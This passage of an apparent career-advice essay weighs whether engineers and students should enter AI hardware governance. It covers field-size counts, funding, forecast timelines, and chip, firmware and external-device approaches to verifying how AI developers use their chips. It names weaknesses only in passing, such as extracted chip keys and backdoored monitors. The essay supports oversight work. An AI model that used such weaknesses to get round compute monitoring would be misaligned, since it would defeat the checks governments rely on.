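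Donating has the same effect on spending as saving, but it leaves nothing to fall back on, and money donated can't also be saved. It seems sensible to save enough for a year without work before donating. The company of like-minded people is harder to rely on, since an engineer's closest friends after five years at a chip maker will probably be other engineers there. Agreeing with one friend to review the decision on a fixed date, say every January, may work better than just hoping to stay in touch.

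Besides higher pay, industry offers better equipment, more colleagues who understand the work and, for many engineers, more interesting problems. Policy jobs are also less secure where they depend on government budgets, political appointments or short contracts. These are good reasons for some people to stay in industry, and an engineer who stays can still advise part-time or move to a security team. Trying policy is fairly low-risk for an experienced engineer, because hardware skills are in demand and a chip maker will usually take back someone who has been away for a year or two. The risk grows with a longer absence, because chip designs change quickly and much of an engineer's knowledge of current products soon goes out of date.

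## How many specialists are needed, and whether there is time to train

Nobody has good figures on whether the field is short of people now, which matters to an engineer deciding whether to leave a chip maker, or whether it will still be short in six years, which matters to a student. The only count of the whole field is from 2023, and newer counts cover either one part of it or a much larger group.

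### Counting the people

In mid-2023, Erich Grunewald's review for 80,000 Hours estimated that the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time people were forecasting AI progress from hardware, and another 10 to 20 were working on other parts of compute governance. Grunewald asked some people in the field, added up those he knew of himself, and adjusted the upper figure for uncertainty. He left out support staff and counted only people whose aim was to reduce existential risk. The total would therefore exclude an engineer who assesses licences at BIS for other reasons, however useful the work.

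Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that about 15 engineers worldwide worked full-time on developing ways to verify how AI developers use their chips. This is the newest figure, and it covers only that specialty. He knew of fewer than a dozen projects, and fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. Milton runs Amodo, the firm that hosted the experiments on electric current, and says he is arguing for his own business. His count may also miss people at chip makers or in secret government programmes.

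Many more people are interested in this work than do it full-time. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a one-day meeting in May on how outsiders could check AI systems. About 40 people came to a workshop in Berkeley that Cankaya describes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, but he calls the field "tiny".

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. It estimates that these groups were growing by about 21% and 30% a year, respectively, but has no separate category for hardware. If hardware work had grown at those rates since mid-2023, it would now employ 25 to 80 people. This is a rough guess, since the underlying count relies on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and intuition, and one commenter thought the true totals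 might be 50–100% higher.

### Signs of demand

Vacancies are the most direct sign of demand, and the evidence from them is mixed. BIS advertised for engineers several times in 2026, while IAPS had no openings in November. 80,000 Hours expects many new regulatory jobs focused on hardware in the next few years. The November rule on rented chips and the three bills in Congress make that plausible, although Congress can give an agency new duties without giving it money to hire.

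In an open letter on 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies also called on the US government to support an international effort to build the verification tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the staff want a neutral way to confirm that every company is slowing at once. The letter is good evidence that people want the technology, but it did not come with funding for engineers.

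Philanthropists have paid for some of this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran an early funding round for the guarantee processors described above. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call that has since closed, Longview Philanthropy planned to give out $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, attempts to break them and efforts to bring people into the field. If an engineer with equipment costs $250,000 a year, that money would pay for 8 to 40 years of one engineer's work. Milton estimates that total spending on verification for international agreements has been less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5 million.

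Cankaya thinks the field lacks both talent and funding. The value of another engineer depends heavily on which is scarcer. If there are grants that nobody qualified applies for, a new engineer adds a new project. If good projects are already going without money, the new engineer competes with them for it, and a donor would help more.

None of this evidence is good enough to say how many specialists the field needs. 80,000 Hours thinks the number is hard to estimate and could change rapidly.

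### What one more person adds

A person who takes a job adds only the difference between their own work and what would have happened without them. Suppose an engineer at BIS would find nine serious mistakes a year in draft rules, and the runner-up for the job would have found seven. Hiring the engineer prevents two mistakes a year. If BIS would otherwise have left the job empty for a year, the engineer prevents nine that year. A full calculation would also add the good the runner-up does instead and subtract the good the engineer would have done elsewhere.

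The gap between the person hired and the runner-up can be large in a government job, even if many people apply. BIS's April job notice did not require knowledge of chips, so the runner-up to a memory specialist might have been an excellent candidate who could not judge a memory limit.

A field can also badly need a skill without needing many people who have it. Suppose a team building a device to record data-centre traffic has experts in networking, cryptography and secure enclosures, but nobody who understands optical components. The first optics specialist lets the team finish the device, while a second might save it a few weeks. Grunewald found that nobody working to reduce existential risk was an expert in certain aspects of AI hardware, and thought that one person who knew about one of them could be very valuable. The researchers he consulted were less sure whether the field needed many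 more people or only a few.

Cankaya names specific skills that the field is missing, including silicon photonics (which sends data through chips as light), analogue circuit design, and experience with programmable chips called FPGAs. He also wants people who have built hardware for high-frequency trading, presumably because trading firms also have to process network traffic with almost no delay. An engineer with one of these skills should probably contact the existing teams now. But the field is short of only one or two people who know silicon photonics, so a hundred students shouldn't all take it up.

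People who start a team are less likely to displace someone else, because they create new jobs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for many more teams, each with its own design. Cankaya says the field also needs founders, salespeople and programme managers. But founders have to raise money, which most engineers have never done.

### How much time is left

Suppose an engineer and a student both start preparing in January 2027. The engineer needs six months to move into governance work and is ready in mid-2027. The student starts a degree that autumn, works for about 18 months after it, and is ready at the start of 2033, after six years in total. The table shows how long each could contribute before the end of the period when their work matters most.

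| | Ready | If it ends in mid-2030 | If it ends at the start of 2040 | If it ends at the start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Mid-2027 | 3 years | 12.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Student | Start of 2033 | None | 7 years | 17 years |

Mid-2030 is in line with the short-timeline forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts when AI systems could take over programming at an AI company. The 2050 date comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026. It is the median expert's date for an AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is underestimating progress.

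These forecasts are about different events, so the forecasters disagree less than the 20-year gap suggests. An AI system could write all of a company's software long before it outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant.

There would still be useful work on hardware after either event. Governments may still need people to inspect data centres after AI systems can do most office jobs. But some of the best opportunities will be over long before either date. If the Chip Security Act passes with its one-year deadline, the Commerce Department will have to decide by the end of 2027 how chipmakers should track their chips. An engineer who is ready in mid-2027 would have six months to help with that decision, while the student would be ready five years too late.

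The engineer could advise staff for three-quarters of the next Congress, which sits from January 2027 to January 2029. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says he thinks these may be the most important two years for AI. He expects members of both parties to support stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling, although President Trump could veto a bill he disliked.

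Delay therefore matters much more if AI progresses quickly. An engineer who first spends another 18 months on a master's degree loses half of the useful time if that time ends in mid-2030, but only a fifteenth if it ends in 2050. People who take the early date seriously should start work with the skills they have.

Government action could also change the dates. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments managed this, the student would have seven years instead of none. But Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a slowdown in which only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. A treaty inspector might well be among them, but most people who had trained for six years to write policy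 memos might not.

The student could help with forecasting long before 2033, but would need the six years to learn to judge a licence application or design a secure circuit.

### New chips, firmware or external devices

Even engineers who are ready in time may choose projects that take too long. Critics of the Chip Security Act said that a major change to a chip's design typically takes two to three years, Transformer reported in 2025. At that pace, if a chip designer began adding a verification feature in mid-2027, the first chips would be finished between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Older chips without the feature would still supply a large share of the world's compute for at least another year.

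Chipmakers could add a feature much sooner by updating firmware, the software built into a device. IAPS estimated that they might be able to introduce location checks this way in as little as six months, so a project begun in mid-2027 could finish around the start of 2028. But new firmware still relies on the secret key in the old chip, which a well-equipped government might extract.

External devices don't rely on the chip, and engineers have begun to try them on real servers. In mid-2026 Amodo was building a pilot that records traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the calculations to check what the chips did. Lucid Computing was testing several methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures. That should make the results more trustworthy than a developer's tests of its own product.

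The people at the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a similar approach, in which technicians fit devices to existing data centres and a separate secure cluster checks the work. Engineers can build small demonstrations from parts already on sale, but a demonstration on one rack is far from a system that rival governments would trust in thousands of buildings. The devices would first have to survive attacks by those governments' best hackers. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by David (in Somerville), concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could turn back on later, once better tools were available.

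Someone who expects the important decisions to come by 2030 should therefore prefer to work on firmware and external devices. Chip features make more sense for someone who expects those decisions later, or whose employer would build the feature anyway because customers want it. Both kinds of work can go on at once, and some chip designers should keep working on new chips, because a design that hasn't been started by 2027 won't be ready in 2030.

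### Will AI systems do the work?

AI systems already do some of the tasks that specialists train for. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* reported in November 2026 that AI was helping to automate formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. Cankaya named formal verification researchers among the people his field lacks, so AI may already be easing one of its shortages. Chip designers use similar proofs to check circuits before manufacture, but someone still has to check that the specification was right and that the factory built the chip as designed.

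Policy analysis may be easier to automate, because much of it is reading and summarising. David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, used AI agents for much of the research and some of the writing in his survey of verification research. He warned that he expected to have made mistakes, and offered to take the post down if experts told him it was harmful. If AI makes such surveys easy to produce, the field will need fewer people to write them, and experts who can find the mistakes will be more valuable.

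Faster analysis also helps less when other steps stay slow. Suppose a proposal takes ten weeks to analyse and ten more to test on a real server and get approved. If AI cuts the analysis to one week, the whole job still takes eleven. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd advises people to keep moving to whatever AI cannot yet do. In hardware governance, that probably means moving from desk research towards testing equipment and negotiating with the people who would have to accept it.

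People will keep some tasks even if AI systems become able to do them. A Chinese official is unlikely to accept an American AI system's assurance that a monitoring device has no backdoor, and will want Chinese engineers to take the device apart. An inspector would also have good reason not to rely on a model made by the company under inspection. Inspectors need permission to enter a data centre, and governments give clearances to people. A court or a minister will also want a person to be accountable for the decision to refuse a licence. Governments could give AI systems more of this authority over time, but they tend to do so more slowly than the technology improves.

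The student faces more risk from automation than the engineer does. If AI advances quickly, it may be able to do junior hardware work before the student graduates. A student who starts anyway should value hands-on work, such as building and breaking devices, over practice in writing summaries.

### The same person in another career

The engineer who has designed memory controllers for eight years would join about 600 people in AI safety research, according to the 2025 count, compared with a few dozen in hardware. The smaller number may mean that hardware is more neglected, but a field can also be small because it has few jobs and uncertain prospects. The engineer's knowledge of memory would help little in most safety research, which requires running experiments on models, and learning to do that well could take a year or more. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, the political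 scientist Robert Trager welcomes the many people working to make AI safe, but puts verification near the top of the other work that is needed.

Verification depends on governments wanting it. Safety research has this weakness to a much lesser degree, because a technique that works can be useful to a single company whatever governments decide. Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how far working verification tools would change leaders' decisions. Some thought the tools would counter the most common argument for racing, that nobody could tell whether the other side had stopped. Others replied that governments currently prefer faster AI and that verification alone would not change their minds.

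Information security is the closest alternative for an engineer who specialises in protecting chips. The same person could protect the secret keys in a treaty device or an AI developer's model weights. Developers need this protection now and will pay for it, with or without a treaty. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and that Congress could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. For most security engineers who can get either job, protecting weights seems the safer choice. Verification could do more good because so few people work on it, but it suits someone who accepts a real chance that no government will ever use the result.

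General AI policy is a better choice for someone who enjoys persuading people more than examining chips. 80,000 Hours expects additional hardware expertise to reach diminishing returns much sooner on topics that are not mainly about hardware. The memory engineer could learn to write about liability law, but would give up the advantage that made policy employers interested. American citizens could also work in national security. According to 80,000 Hours, relatively few people in that field know about the full range of risks from advanced AI, though entry is slow and much of the work is classified.

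The student does not have to choose among these until around 2029. A computer engineering degree with courses in security and machine learning leaves all four open, and by then the student will know much more about AI progress and chip policy. If hardware governance does not need new people at that point, chip companies and security teams probably still will.
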